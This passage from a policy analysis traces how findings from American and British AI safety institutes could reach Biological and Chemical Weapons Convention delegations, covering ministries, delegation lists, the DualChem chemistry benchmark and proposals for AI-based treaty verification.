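No second edition appears to have been published since the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. In November, the institute's website still linked to the first edition in a banner above posts such as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The lack of a second edition is weak evidence of greater secrecy, because a yearly report would not be due until later in December.

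The institute has continued to publish on narrower subjects. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared the day after the move. In the spring, while it was still in the science department, UK AISI published an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US center has apparently not published a report on a named American model since the halt. UK AISI could become more cautious about what it publishes, because Britain depends on American companies for early access to their models and the White House tried in September to delay that access.

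### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

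The companies and some US officials therefore knew the most, an ally received a briefing, and the public learned that the weaknesses were real but posed no immediate threat. Neither the US center nor the British institute appears in these accounts. The finding went to agencies that protect codes and networks, so its subject mattered more than where either country had put its AI testers.

The case also shows that governments may try to control research as well as its publication. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

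A delegation could use a confirmation like the British one in talks with rivals because it is short, public and from a second government. But Britain is a close American ally, and a Russian or Chinese delegate can't check the claim without knowing the method.

A similar finding in biology would be harder to publish, even after a delay. Organizations can replace weak cryptography, and both companies plan to finish switching to newer standards in the first half of 2027. The details will become less dangerous as others switch too. A method for growing a virus could stay dangerous for decades, so a government might never make it public.

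### Whether a civilian ministry protects openness

The June halt and Britain's two years of mostly private results both count against the claim that a civilian ministry protects an institute's freedom to publish. But a civilian ministry may still make it harder to withhold results unnoticed. The center's tests are normally unclassified, so officials had to intervene to keep the results private. Journalists found out, and politicians from both parties complained. The NSA can withhold the results of its hacking tests without such an intervention, because the June order classified those tests from the start.

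The administration has also been secretive about the rules for that testing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the White House would not say whether it would publish its voluntary framework, and that leading AI companies had not seen the details before a briefing the same day. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

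Outsiders may therefore notice more easily when an institute in a civilian ministry goes quiet, but they can't necessarily find out why. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the halt by September 1. In November, the White House still didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

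## Who prepares American and British delegations to weapons-treaty meetings

Even when an institute is free to share a finding, someone must pass it to the officials who write a delegation's brief. In Washington, most of those officials work in a bureau that the State Department created in 2025, while a different bureau deals with threats from AI. In London, they work mainly in the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC), which several departments jointly staff. Neither government listed anyone from its AI institute in its delegation to either of the annual meetings on biological and chemical weapons in late 2025.

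Some departments that work with the institutes did attend. The US Commerce Department, which hosts the US center, sent an engineer to the chemical weapons meeting, and Britain's defense laboratory sent seven people to the two meetings. Both governments could therefore pass an AI finding to a delegation through these connections, but it is much less clear whether anyone uses them this way.

### One bureau for the treaties, another for AI

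Until July 2025, two State Department bureaus shared the work on weapons treaties. The department then merged them into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN), which handles nuclear arms control and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees ACN, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the old bureaus had been "often at odds with each other".

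The same reorganization created the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers cyberspace, outer space, undersea cables, quantum computing and AI, and leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. A finding that a model helps people make a nerve agent would concern both bureaus, ACN because of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and Emerging Threats because it involves AI. Both report to DiNanno, so he could settle a disagreement between them. He also led the US delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meeting in December 2025. But he did not tell the senators how the bureaus would divide such a case, and did not mention the US center.

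ACN also has its own AI project. DiNanno said the bureau was trying to build, "in the very near term", the AI verification system that President Trump wants for the BWC. Such a system would use AI to check whether states obey the treaty. That differs from testing whether a model helps someone break it, but an arms-control office that needs AI specialists for verification has a reason to get to know the center.

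Before the merger, current and former officials warned that it would probably leave the government less able to deal with arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, there would be fewer senior officials, with less time for each subject, and the department could lose specialized knowledge through staff cuts and retirements. The Carnegie Endowment disagreed, arguing that having one assistant secretary instead of two would do no harm because the real obstacles were Russia's and China's lack of interest in arms control. It said money and support for the staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus.

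The merger gives an AI institute one clear advantage, a single bureau to contact. Carnegie pointed out that both of the old bureaus had offices working on aspects of biological weapons, so an outsider with a finding might not have known which to call. The new bureau's staff may not have time to listen, though. The successes DiNanno listed for ACN's first months were mostly nuclear trade agreements, visa refusals and intercepted shipments, and a brief on AI and chemistry would have to compete with that work.

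The department has also moved its chemical weapons staff before. In 2010 a newly renamed arms-control bureau took over the lead on the CWC, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*. The bureau had been renamed again by 2024, and a year later it was part of ACN. An institute that relied on personal contacts would have had to check them after each change.

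### Who clears an instruction

At least two offices in ACN deal with chemical and biological weapons. The Office of Chemical and Biological Convention Affairs seems to handle the treaties, judging by its name and its acting director's place on the November 2025 delegation to The Hague. An earlier version of the office led the department's work on the CWC and assessed states' compliance with both conventions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Office of Chemical and Biological Weapons Affairs*. It was also the US National Authority, the body each CWC member names to carry out the treaty at home.

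The U.S. State Department's Office of WMD and Missile Controls tries to stop the spread of weapons and the materials for making them. According to a 2026 department job notice, the office's deputy director leads the bureau in overseeing and clearing diplomatic instructions on the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The deputy also supervises interagency work on export licenses, sanctions and visa checks, and advises the president through the National Security Council staff.

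In a notice from about 2024, the U.S. State Department described the deputy director of the earlier treaty office as reviewing formal proposals and statements on chemical weapons. If the present office works the same way, its deputy director would see a passage about AI in such a statement before an American diplomat delivered it in The Hague.

That reviewer may not be a scientist. For the 2026 job, the department accepted degrees in subjects such as history, economics and international relations. It wanted applicants who knew about the technology of chemical and biological weapons, but did not ask for knowledge of AI. An official with this background could probably judge whether a sentence fits American policy, but would need help judging whether it overstates a test result.

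### What other American departments contribute

The Defense Department has its own managers for the biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons treaties. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Threat Reduction and Arms Control*, they make sure the armed forces comply with each treaty and meet its reporting deadlines. They work with the department's policy office, the Joint Staff and other agencies. These officials would pay close attention if a proposed statement on AI created new duties for the military, such as opening a laboratory's AI tests to foreign visitors. They have less reason to look for test results that a diplomat might want.

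The Energy Department contributes scientists. It sent two advisers to the December 2025 BWC meeting, one for science and technology. The Energy and Defense departments are also founding members of TRAINS, the task force that the US center chairs, so people in both departments may already know what the center has found.

The Commerce Department also has a treaty role, but in a different part of the department from the center. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the lead agency for ensuring that American companies comply with the CWC, according to BIS's *Office of Nonproliferation and Foreign Policy Controls (NFPC)*. The bureau also helps improve how other countries carry out the BWC. Its scientists decide on export licenses for certain chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and represent Commerce in the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate such controls. In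 mid-2025 the posts of director for the whole office and for its chemical and biological division were both vacant, so the center's staff might have had trouble finding a senior person to consult there.

The role of the intelligence agencies is the hardest to see. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) includes parts of the intelligence community in the small group of experts that American arms control has relied on. The State Department's 2026 job notice required a top secret clearance and access to a further category of closely held intelligence, so the people who approve instructions evidently read secret reports. An intelligence assessment of AI and chemical weapons could reach them without the center's involvement.

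### Britain's shared center

The British government set up CPACC after promising seven new joint units in its 2015 defense review. The center opened at the Ministry of Defence in July 2016 and put policy staff from the foreign, defense, trade and business departments in one place, according to the UK Government's *Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre* (2016). Later reorganizations replaced the trade and business departments, and it is unclear which departments supply those staff now.

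CPACC is a joint unit of the kind some people would like to see for AI. Its diplomats share an office with defense officials and can get their opinion without writing to another ministry. But its founding departments did not include a science ministry or the Cabinet Office, so neither of the AI institute's two hosts had staff there at the start.

Most of CPACC's technical advice comes from outside. For chemical and biological weapons, the main source is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), whose specialists travel with British delegations. For nuclear weapons, it is the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's warheads. In the early 2020s, the UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament that five of its officials worked on nuclear disarmament and counter-proliferation inside CPACC. Another 44 people, in the ministry's nuclear organization and at the weapons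 establishment, were researching how to verify arms control and detect nuclear tests.

Those figures show that a small policy team can draw on a lot of technical work, and that the technical staff don't need to belong to CPACC as long as answering its questions is part of their job. The AI institute has well over 44 technical experts, but the government has not publicly given any of them that job.

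### Two tasks in the biological security report

The UK Government's latest report on biological security, published on July 14, 2026, divides the work into 15 "outcomes", each led by a department or unit. The science department led on responsible innovation, and CPACC led on preventing states and others from developing or using biological weapons. The report lists the AI institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* under the science department's outcome, alongside guidance on genomic data and the screening of made-to-order DNA, and lists the BWC negotiations under CPACC's outcome.

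The institute does not appear in the achievements reported under CPACC's outcome, and the BWC does not appear in those reported under the science department's. For the coming year, the government promised a second edition of the trends report to "help inform policy development" on the risks of combining AI and biology, but it did not say that the negotiators in Geneva would read it.

This division of responsibility is formal, and officials may well have worked across it. CPACC's outcome includes papers for the Australia Group on the risks of AI, and someone who understood AI must have contributed to them. Both outcomes also belong to the prevention part of the strategy, and the government says it held senior meetings to connect the different parts. But the report does not specify who must tell the BWC team about a dangerous model.

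The government already shares other biological information more systematically. Fourteen departments and agencies use its Biothreats Radar, which combines government data with public sources to track outbreaks. Officials used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The report describes no similar tool for findings about AI models. A short, regularly updated note would probably be enough, since there are far fewer models than disease reports.

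Eight days after the report came out, the prime minister abolished the science department and divided its work, so the tasks listed under responsible innovation now have at least two owners. The change may still have helped by putting the institute in the same department as the people who can ask CPACC whether it has seen a finding. That department, the Cabinet Office, coordinates the whole biological security strategy and runs several of its outcomes, including the plans for responding to an attack.

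### Who went to Geneva and The Hague

Participant lists are the best public evidence of which departments take part. The figures below come from the provisional list that UNODA (2025) published for the December 2025 BWC meeting and the list that OPCW (2025) issued for the annual CWC conference of November 24–28.

| Delegation | People listed | Foreign ministry and its missions | Defense | Others |
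|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, BWC | 17 | 10 | 3 | Energy 2, Health 2 |
| United States, CWC | 10 | 8 | 1 | Commerce 1 |
| United Kingdom, BWC | 12 | 7 | 1, from Dstl | CPACC 4 |
| United Kingdom, CWC | 20 | 8 | 10, including 6 from Dstl | Energy 2 |

The count of seven for Britain at the BWC is partly a guess, because several entries give a job title such as "Legal Advisor" but no department.

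The two American delegations drew on different departments. Energy and Health went to Geneva but not to The Hague, while Commerce went only to The Hague. This complicates the argument about where to put the US center, because a center in the Energy Department would have had colleagues only on the biological delegation, and one in Commerce only on the chemical delegation. One meeting of each kind is not enough to establish a pattern, but Commerce's presence in The Hague makes sense, since the CWC subjects the chemical industry to duties and inspections and the BWC has no comparable inspections.

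Britain sent six delegates from Dstl, its defence laboratory, to the chemical meeting, including the head of its toxins team and the head of its work on tracing chemical and biological attacks. The US list includes an engineer from the Commerce Department and the director of a Defense Department program for eliminating chemical weapons, but nobody from a national laboratory. US experts may have advised by phone or come at other times of the year.

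One person from each country attended both meetings, a State Department lawyer for the United States and a deputy head of CPACC for Britain. If an institute could brief only one official in each capital, these two would be sensible choices, because they could use the same explanation of a model evaluation at both treaties' meetings.

AI experts went to Geneva, but not in the American or British delegations. The organization INHR listed among its representatives Anthropic's head of global affairs, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, and someone from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funding body that the British government set up. Because they represented a nongovernmental organization, they could attend only the public sessions. In The Hague, the head of a UN center on AI and robotics attended as an observer.

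Singapore and South Korea both have AI safety institutes, but neither listed anyone from its institute among its delegates in Geneva. Singapore did send two defense officials who work on international security and emerging technologies and might follow AI as part of their jobs.

### What the lists can't show

A list of participants doesn't show which of the people registered, if any, helped write the brief. The US center could have supplied a paragraph for an American statement without sending anyone, and a department that sent a delegate might have written nothing. Any intelligence officers who attended would be unlikely to be listed under their agency's name.

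Delegation lists can leave unclear where people work. The list for The Hague puts one deputy head of CPACC under Defence and another under the Foreign Office, while the Geneva list puts the second under CPACC. An AI institute employee could likewise be listed only under the host ministry. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because nobody on the British lists came from the science department, which hosted the institute at the time, and the only Commerce official on the American lists worked for BIS.

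Listed delegates aren't guaranteed a place in the hall either. Each delegation had four seats at the CWC conference, two of them at a desk with a microphone, according to the OPCW's *Practical Information for Delegates* (2025). At least sixteen of the twenty British delegates were therefore outside the hall at any moment, perhaps in smaller meetings or at the embassy. An AI specialist who traveled to The Hague might have spent the week answering messages from the people at the desk, and could have done that from London.

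The foreign ministry usually also controls delegates' credentials. The head of state or government, the foreign minister, or someone acting for them must issue the credentials of a state's representative, according to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties*. An AI safety institute cannot appoint its own representative to the conference, whichever department hosts it.

The lists also change. The Geneva list is provisional, and the meeting's report refers to a separate list of everyone who took part (UNODA, 2025). In January 2026 the OPCW corrected its list, changing two Iranian technical experts from advisers to alternates, a higher rank (*List of Participants of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2026). Newer lists exist for the BWC Working Group's February and August 2026 sessions (CBW Events, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*).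 Delegations to those sessions may have differed, especially as concern about AI grew during the year.

### How a chemistry finding could reach The Hague

On October 28, 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for testing AI models. Scale built it with the US center under a research agreement the two announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. The questions cover dual-use topics such as designing molecules and carrying out syntheses, where the same answer could help someone make a medicine or a poison.

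Scale tried the questions on about 30 leading models. They typically answered half correctly, and the best answered about two thirds correctly. More worryingly, models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and then answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

This result matters for the CWC because safeguards that ignore the level of risk may not stop someone who asks about a weapon in the language of ordinary chemistry. An American delegate could use the result to argue that the OPCW should follow AI more closely. The table shows how the finding might reach that delegate.

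| Step | Office | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | Scale AI and the US center | They built DualChem together, and Scale tested about 30 models | The center works out what the results mean for chemical weapons |
| 2. Commerce's treaty staff | BIS | It oversees industry's compliance with the CWC and sent an engineer to The Hague in 2025 | The center tells BIS about the finding |
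| 3. State's treaty office | Office of Chemical and Biological Convention Affairs | Its acting director was on the 2025 delegation | BIS passes the finding on, and the office decides to use it |
| 4. State's AI staff | Bureau of Emerging Threats | It leads the department's work on AI threats | The treaty office asks for its opinion |
| 5. Clearance | State's lawyers, the Defense Department and other interested agencies | Interested agencies can comment on or clear a delegation's papers | These particular offices clear the sentence, and someone checks it with the center |
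| 6. Delivery | US mission to the OPCW | The ambassador there headed the 2025 delegation | A diplomat raises the finding with other members |

Every office in the table exists, and most have a documented role in the treaty or in AI, but there is no evidence that any of them passed this finding to the next. The weakest connection is probably between the center and BIS. They share a department, but the center belongs to NIST and works on measurement, while BIS works on licenses and compliance. No published instruction requires either to inform the other about AI and chemical weapons.

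The center could get around that gap by presenting DualChem to TRAINS, where a Defense official might pass it to the department's treaty managers. A State Department official could also read the main results, which Scale published. The treaty office would then have the finding without help from Commerce, but would still need someone to explain it. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

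Scale wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, but the results FedScoop reported measure accuracy and refusals, so a delegate should not present them as a measure of uplift. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which means other governments can't repeat the test. A skeptical delegation could also point out that the company hopes to build more tests for the government.

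Scale published DualChem's results, so the pause that officials imposed on the US center's own reports in June may not have applied to them. Agreements of this kind could give diplomats something to quote even while the center isn't publishing.

If the 2026 conference followed the previous year's calendar, it opened about four weeks after DualChem came out. That was just enough time to clear two sentences if the treaty office learned of the finding in the first week. If it missed the conference, the United States could still raise the subject at a later meeting, because it keeps a mission in The Hague all year.

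In Britain, the same finding could reach the CWC delegation more directly, because Dstl already works with the AI institute and had six people on that delegation. A Dstl chemist who helped to assess a model could explain the result to a colleague leaving for The Hague. The partnership and the six delegates are on record, but the conversation is an inference, and the laboratory is large enough that the two chemists might never have met. CPACC would still have to approve anything a British diplomat said in public.

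## What AI evidence has reached treaty meetings, and by which route

Speakers often discussed AI at weapons-treaty meetings in 2025 and 2026, but public examples of delegates using an AI safety institute's test results there are hard to find. Most speakers raised AI in general terms, as a reason to strengthen a treaty. The closest example is from February 2026, when a member of the EU AI Office's safety unit spoke at an online briefing for members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

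The table lists the main items. "Unclear" means public descriptions mention no institute tests, although the full document or talk may have used some.

| Date | Item | Who produced it | Route | Cites an institute's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Proposal to verify the BWC with AI | President Trump; drafters unknown | Leader's speech | None known |
| From 2025 | Study of AI for the OPCW | Independent scientists | Scientific advisory body | Unclear |
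| 2025–26 | Science paper for the BWC | British government | National paper | Unclear |
| 2025–26 | Paper on AI risks for the Australia Group | British government | National paper, outside the treaties | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Event on AI and BWC verification | US government | Side event | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Recommendations to BWC members | Panel of outside experts | UN research institute | None known |
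| February 2026 | Briefing on frontier AI | Four speakers, one from the EU AI Office | UN briefing | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Remarks on viruses designed with AI | Chair of the BWC Working Group | Speech | None known |
| December 2026 | Warning about AI and biological weapons | UN Secretary-General | Leader's speech | None known |

### What governments put on paper

In August 2025 the BWC's Working Group set aside two days for scientific and technological developments. Delegates had run out of statements by lunchtime on the second day, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Russia submitted the only working paper on the subject, which set out principles for the planned science advisory body.

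A delegation with good test results might still have struggled to get them into the text. Several delegations objected to paragraphs in the chair's draft that named particular technologies, arguing that the wording should be "technology-agnostic" so it would not go out of date. They had a point, since many analysts think the BWC has lasted partly because it doesn't list the technologies it covers. A result about one AI model is therefore too specific for a BWC decision, but it could still help a delegate argue that members need regular advice on science.

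Delegations had even less opportunity to present evidence on AI at the annual meeting in December 2025. Russia raised procedural objections, and the meeting opened and closed on the same day. Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead of reading them aloud, and the final list of documents included 44 working papers. Some of these may discuss AI, but nobody could present them or answer questions about them at the meeting.

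Two British papers come closer to the subject. *Scientific and Technological Advances in the Life Sciences since 1975* used the past 50 years of biology to argue for the BWC's science advisory body. It was a "non-paper", an informal document that a government circulates without official status. The UK Government says it presented this paper to support the case for reform. The other paper covered the risks of AI and went to the Australia Group, the export-control forum.

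The government's account of these papers doesn't mention the AI Security Institute's tests. The papers could easily have included the institute's published findings, or unpublished ones supplied on request, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The Australia Group may have been the better audience for such findings. Russia, China and Iran don't belong to it, so Britain could speak more freely there than at the BWC. Its members also set export controls, for which test results could be especially useful. Britain proposed and set up a G7 working group on biological weapons, which covers advances in technology among other subjects. Britain seems to take much of its detailed work on new technology to small groups of allies.

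National laboratories' findings reach the treaty bodies when a government wants to accuse another state. Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands analyzed samples taken from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine. Britain included the poisoning among the Russian violations it reported to the treaty bodies. A test showing that an AI model helps beginners grow viruses does not implicate any government, so no foreign ministry has the same reason to press for its use.

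### The February 2026 briefing

On February 5, 2026, four days before the Working Group's next session, UNIDIR and the BWC's secretariat held a 90-minute online briefing on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) names four speakers:

- Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the AI Safety Unit of the EU AI Office
- Hamza Chaudhry, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI
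- Brian Tse, from Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety
- Cecil Abungu, from the University of Cambridge

Nobody from the American or British institute was among them. The UN research institute and the secretariat arranged the event, so Grosse-Holz could take part without a place on a delegation or a brief from a foreign ministry.

It is less clear whether members heard any evidence. UNIDIR describes a discussion that covered how governments could oversee AI, anticipate its risks and cooperate, and that paired each problem with a possible response. The description doesn't mention test results. The speakers may have cited some, but the event was mainly about governance.

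There is also little sign that the briefing affected the negotiations. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), when delegates met the following week, their discussions of science were mostly about how to appoint experts, who would pay for them and what kinds of report they should write. Those were the questions under negotiation, so even an excellent briefing on AI models might have changed nothing that week. Any effect would have been on what delegates asked their capitals afterwards.

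UNIDIR has arranged other contacts of this kind. One expert on the panel whose recommendations it published in January 2026 wanted codes of conduct for scientists to cover people who work in AI and computational biology. According to UNIDIR, the expert argued that existing guidelines are written mainly for people who handle pathogens in laboratories, while much of the risk now comes from engineers with no biosecurity training. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reports further dialogues on subjects ranging from scientific advice to practical tools.

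Nongovernmental groups also bring science to delegations. During the August 2025 session, Russia remarked that these groups had submitted more in writing than the member states had. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says such groups can explain complicated science in terms that delegations can act on. An AI institute's liaison officer would do similar work. But an outside group can explain only what an institute has published, and the group chooses what to emphasize.

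### Trump's proposal for AI verification

The most prominent statement about AI and the Biological Weapons Convention came from US President Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reports that Trump said this would help prevent disasters and that many countries were continuing very risky research.

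Nobody outside the government seems to know who prepared the proposal. CBW Events wrote that the origin of the idea was unclear to outsiders. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes a search for the prepared text on the websites of the White House, the State Department and the US mission to the UN, which found no official version. The recording and transcript include Trump's unscripted asides, so some of the policy remarks may not have gone through interagency coordination.

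Checking whether governments obey the treaty differs from the US center's work of testing AI models. But a promise that "everyone can trust" a system is partly a claim about measurement, which is NIST's specialty. Suppose an AI system screened records from 10,000 laboratories, five of which were hiding weapons work. If it caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 105 alarms, about 100 of them false. Each false alarm might start a diplomatic dispute. Before any government relied on such a system, someone would have to measure its error rate in conditions that rivals accepted.

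CBW Events raised two other problems. If members shared one system, governments might have to train it on classified information, which could then leak. And people usually can't see how an AI system reached its answer, so a government accused on the basis of that answer would have an easy reason to reject it.

The United States followed up at the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI. On December 15, 2025, the day of the short annual BWC meeting, it hosted a side event in Geneva. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno attended, which CBW Events took as a sign of high-level political interest, though many aspects of the proposal were still unresolved. The administration did not publicly give the US center a role in any of this.

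Analysts disagreed about how to respond. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged BWC members to spend less time examining the details and more time using the political opening. That advice made sense in December 2025, when there were few details to examine. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* was more cautious, arguing that AI can't create a verification system that members have not agreed to but could help them collect, compare and interpret information under the existing rules.

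The second view fits the later negotiations better. In August 2026 the United States was still questioning the words "legally binding" in the text on verification, and the proposal wasn't among the main disputes that CBW Events reported from that session. For now, AI is more likely to help with modest tasks than to enforce the treaty. For example, SIPRI points out that laboratories are replacing paper records with digital ones, so officials checking how a laboratory works can use AI to search much more information.

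### Advice at the OPCW and in nuclear talks

The OPCW already has the kind of science body that BWC members are trying to create. Its Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who advise the director-general. Governments nominate candidates, and the director-general chooses among them after consultations.

The OPCW held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and in 2025 a temporary working group of the board began to study the subject. AI matters to the OPCW because it could help inspectors and laboratories analyze what they find, and because it could help someone design or make a toxic chemical. Institute tests mostly concern the risk of misuse.

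It is unclear whether the board has used any institute's results, but it could do so without much help from diplomats. A member could read DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with the US center, and discuss it with the other experts. The finding could then reach every member state in the board's advice, without passing through the Commerce and State departments. A delegate from a country that distrusts Washington might also take the finding more seriously from an international board.

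A board takes time to give advice, though, and its members have to agree on what the evidence means. An institute that found an urgent danger would still do better to tell its own government first.

The public record is hardest to assess for nuclear weapons. A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was scheduled for April 27 to May 22, 2026, and it is unclear whether any delegation there drew on an institute's tests. Much of the diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons concerns whether people will keep control of launch decisions. Testing whether a chatbot could help an outsider build a bomb doesn't address that. Where such a test is relevant, the results are often classified, so delegates couldn't quote them.

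### A science advisory body for the BWC

The BWC's planned advisory body could give institutes their most regular route to the treaty's member states. Under the draft, a Review Group would be open to experts from all member states, while a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do much of the detailed work. Committee members would serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Member states' regular contributions would cover the costs of the committee's experts, which should make it easier for poorer countries to take part.

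The body could also set up temporary working groups on particular subjects, and AI would fit most naturally in one of these. Each group would need 60 days' notice before its first meeting, which is quick for treaty diplomacy but long enough for AI developers to release several new models. A group's members could agree to start sooner, an exception negotiators included because some scientific questions can't wait.

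A government could nominate an institute scientist to the Reporting Committee or send them to the Review Group. The draft discussed in February 2026 would also let the body's chair approve observers in writing. In most cases, the institute would still need someone in its own government to put a name forward, and the people who handle BWC nominations may not know its staff. A scientist employed by the government might also find it hard to contradict their own delegation.

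National academies of science have already simulated a meeting of a science and technology advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies, organized the exercise in Trieste, Italy, on February 27 and 28, 2024. Experts from all five of the UN's regional groups considered the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and for cooperation under the BWC, according to the partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

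The Trieste meeting is good evidence that scientists from very different countries can hold a structured discussion of AI and biological weapons. It is weaker evidence about how institute findings are used, because Britain's institute was less than four months old and the experts had little government testing to draw on. A simulation also can't show what diplomats would do with the advice.

In February 2026 CBW Events estimated that only a handful of national delegates had been through earlier efforts to teach them how science advice works. Others who had taken part had moved to new posts. The way delegates phrase a question affects the answer they get, but some seemed to imagine that they would simply ask, receive an answer and act on it. Almost any expert could say yes if asked whether AI increases the risk of biological weapons, but delegates would need an institute's data to find out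 which steps a beginner can now complete with a particular kind of model.

Members also disagree about what the body may discuss. Under the February draft, the review conference would choose the body's broad themes "by consensus", but some delegations wanted to delete those words. If they stay, one government could block AI as a theme. In December 2025 Iran argued that new biological science with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the BWC, because the chemical treaty would cover it. CBW Events warned that if chemical-weapons officials likewise left such work to the BWC, neither treaty would cover it. An AI model that helps design toxins could then fall outside both treaties, because toxins belong to both biology and chemistry.

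### The talks in December 2026

The members have made progress on the advisory body. In October 2025 the chair of the BWC Working Group, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for members to adopt that December. Meyer shortened it before the session, but delegates got only as far as page 21 of 29. By the end of the February 2026 session they had agreed, formally or informally, on about 75% of a later draft. After the August session the figure was 93.5%, according to CBW Events. That percentage slightly overstates their progress, because the remaining passages are the ones members find hardest.

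Opening the August session, Meyer urged them on by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to understand and control it. His reference to actual scientific results was more specific than most speeches on the subject. But designing a new virus in a laboratory is different from helping an untrained person make a known one, which is what uplift tests try to measure.

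The Working Group's final session opened on December 7, 2026, with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports his warning that AI and other advances are making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. Guterres also pointed out that the BWC has no permanent body to assess new science. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the speech as a call for urgent action. Guterres's purpose was to get governments to finish a negotiation, so his message would have been the same with or without test results.

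The group has until December 11 to agree on its report. The annual meeting of BWC members, scheduled for December 14 to 16, is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to approve the advisory body. Meyer wants that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise members might have to wait for the next one in 2032. Some delegates have privately wondered about using another forum if the talks fail, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. An institute that is counting on the new body should therefore have another way to reach delegations in 2027.

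### Why the talks on autonomous weapons are different

Governments also meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Technical knowledge reaches these talks much more directly, because the defense ministries that develop, buy and use the weapons regularly send officials and military lawyers. The US Defense Department has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, so American delegates came with definitions and rules that their government already used.

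In those talks, the ministry with the expertise offers its opinion without being asked, because a new rule could stop it from buying a weapon or force it to change how soldiers use one. An AI safety institute has no comparable stake in the BWC. Its work changes little whether or not delegates agree on a paragraph about science, and it may not know that they are discussing one.

Defense ministries' evidence is open to doubt because an army that wants an autonomous weapon has reasons to describe it as precise and well controlled, and can keep contrary test results secret. AI safety institutes could in principle offer a second opinion, but most test general-purpose models rather than weapons, and outsiders would struggle to get access to a military system.

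Having experts in the delegations has not made agreement easy either. Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" in November 2026 was about whether governments should commit to making rules, so adding another engineer to a delegation would probably not have resolved it.

### How findings could arrive without a label

Institute findings may have influenced treaty meetings without leaving a public trace. Britain's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has been available to every delegation since December 2025, and diplomats often omit the source of a technical point to save time. Its findings on laboratory advice could therefore have shaped a speech that didn't mention it.

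AI companies are another possible route, since industry representatives attended the December 2025 meeting in Geneva. Developers learn what the British institute finds in their models, so people from the industry can know about weaknesses that diplomats don't. But a company has commercial reasons to be selective about what it tells governments, and it may have promised the institute confidentiality.

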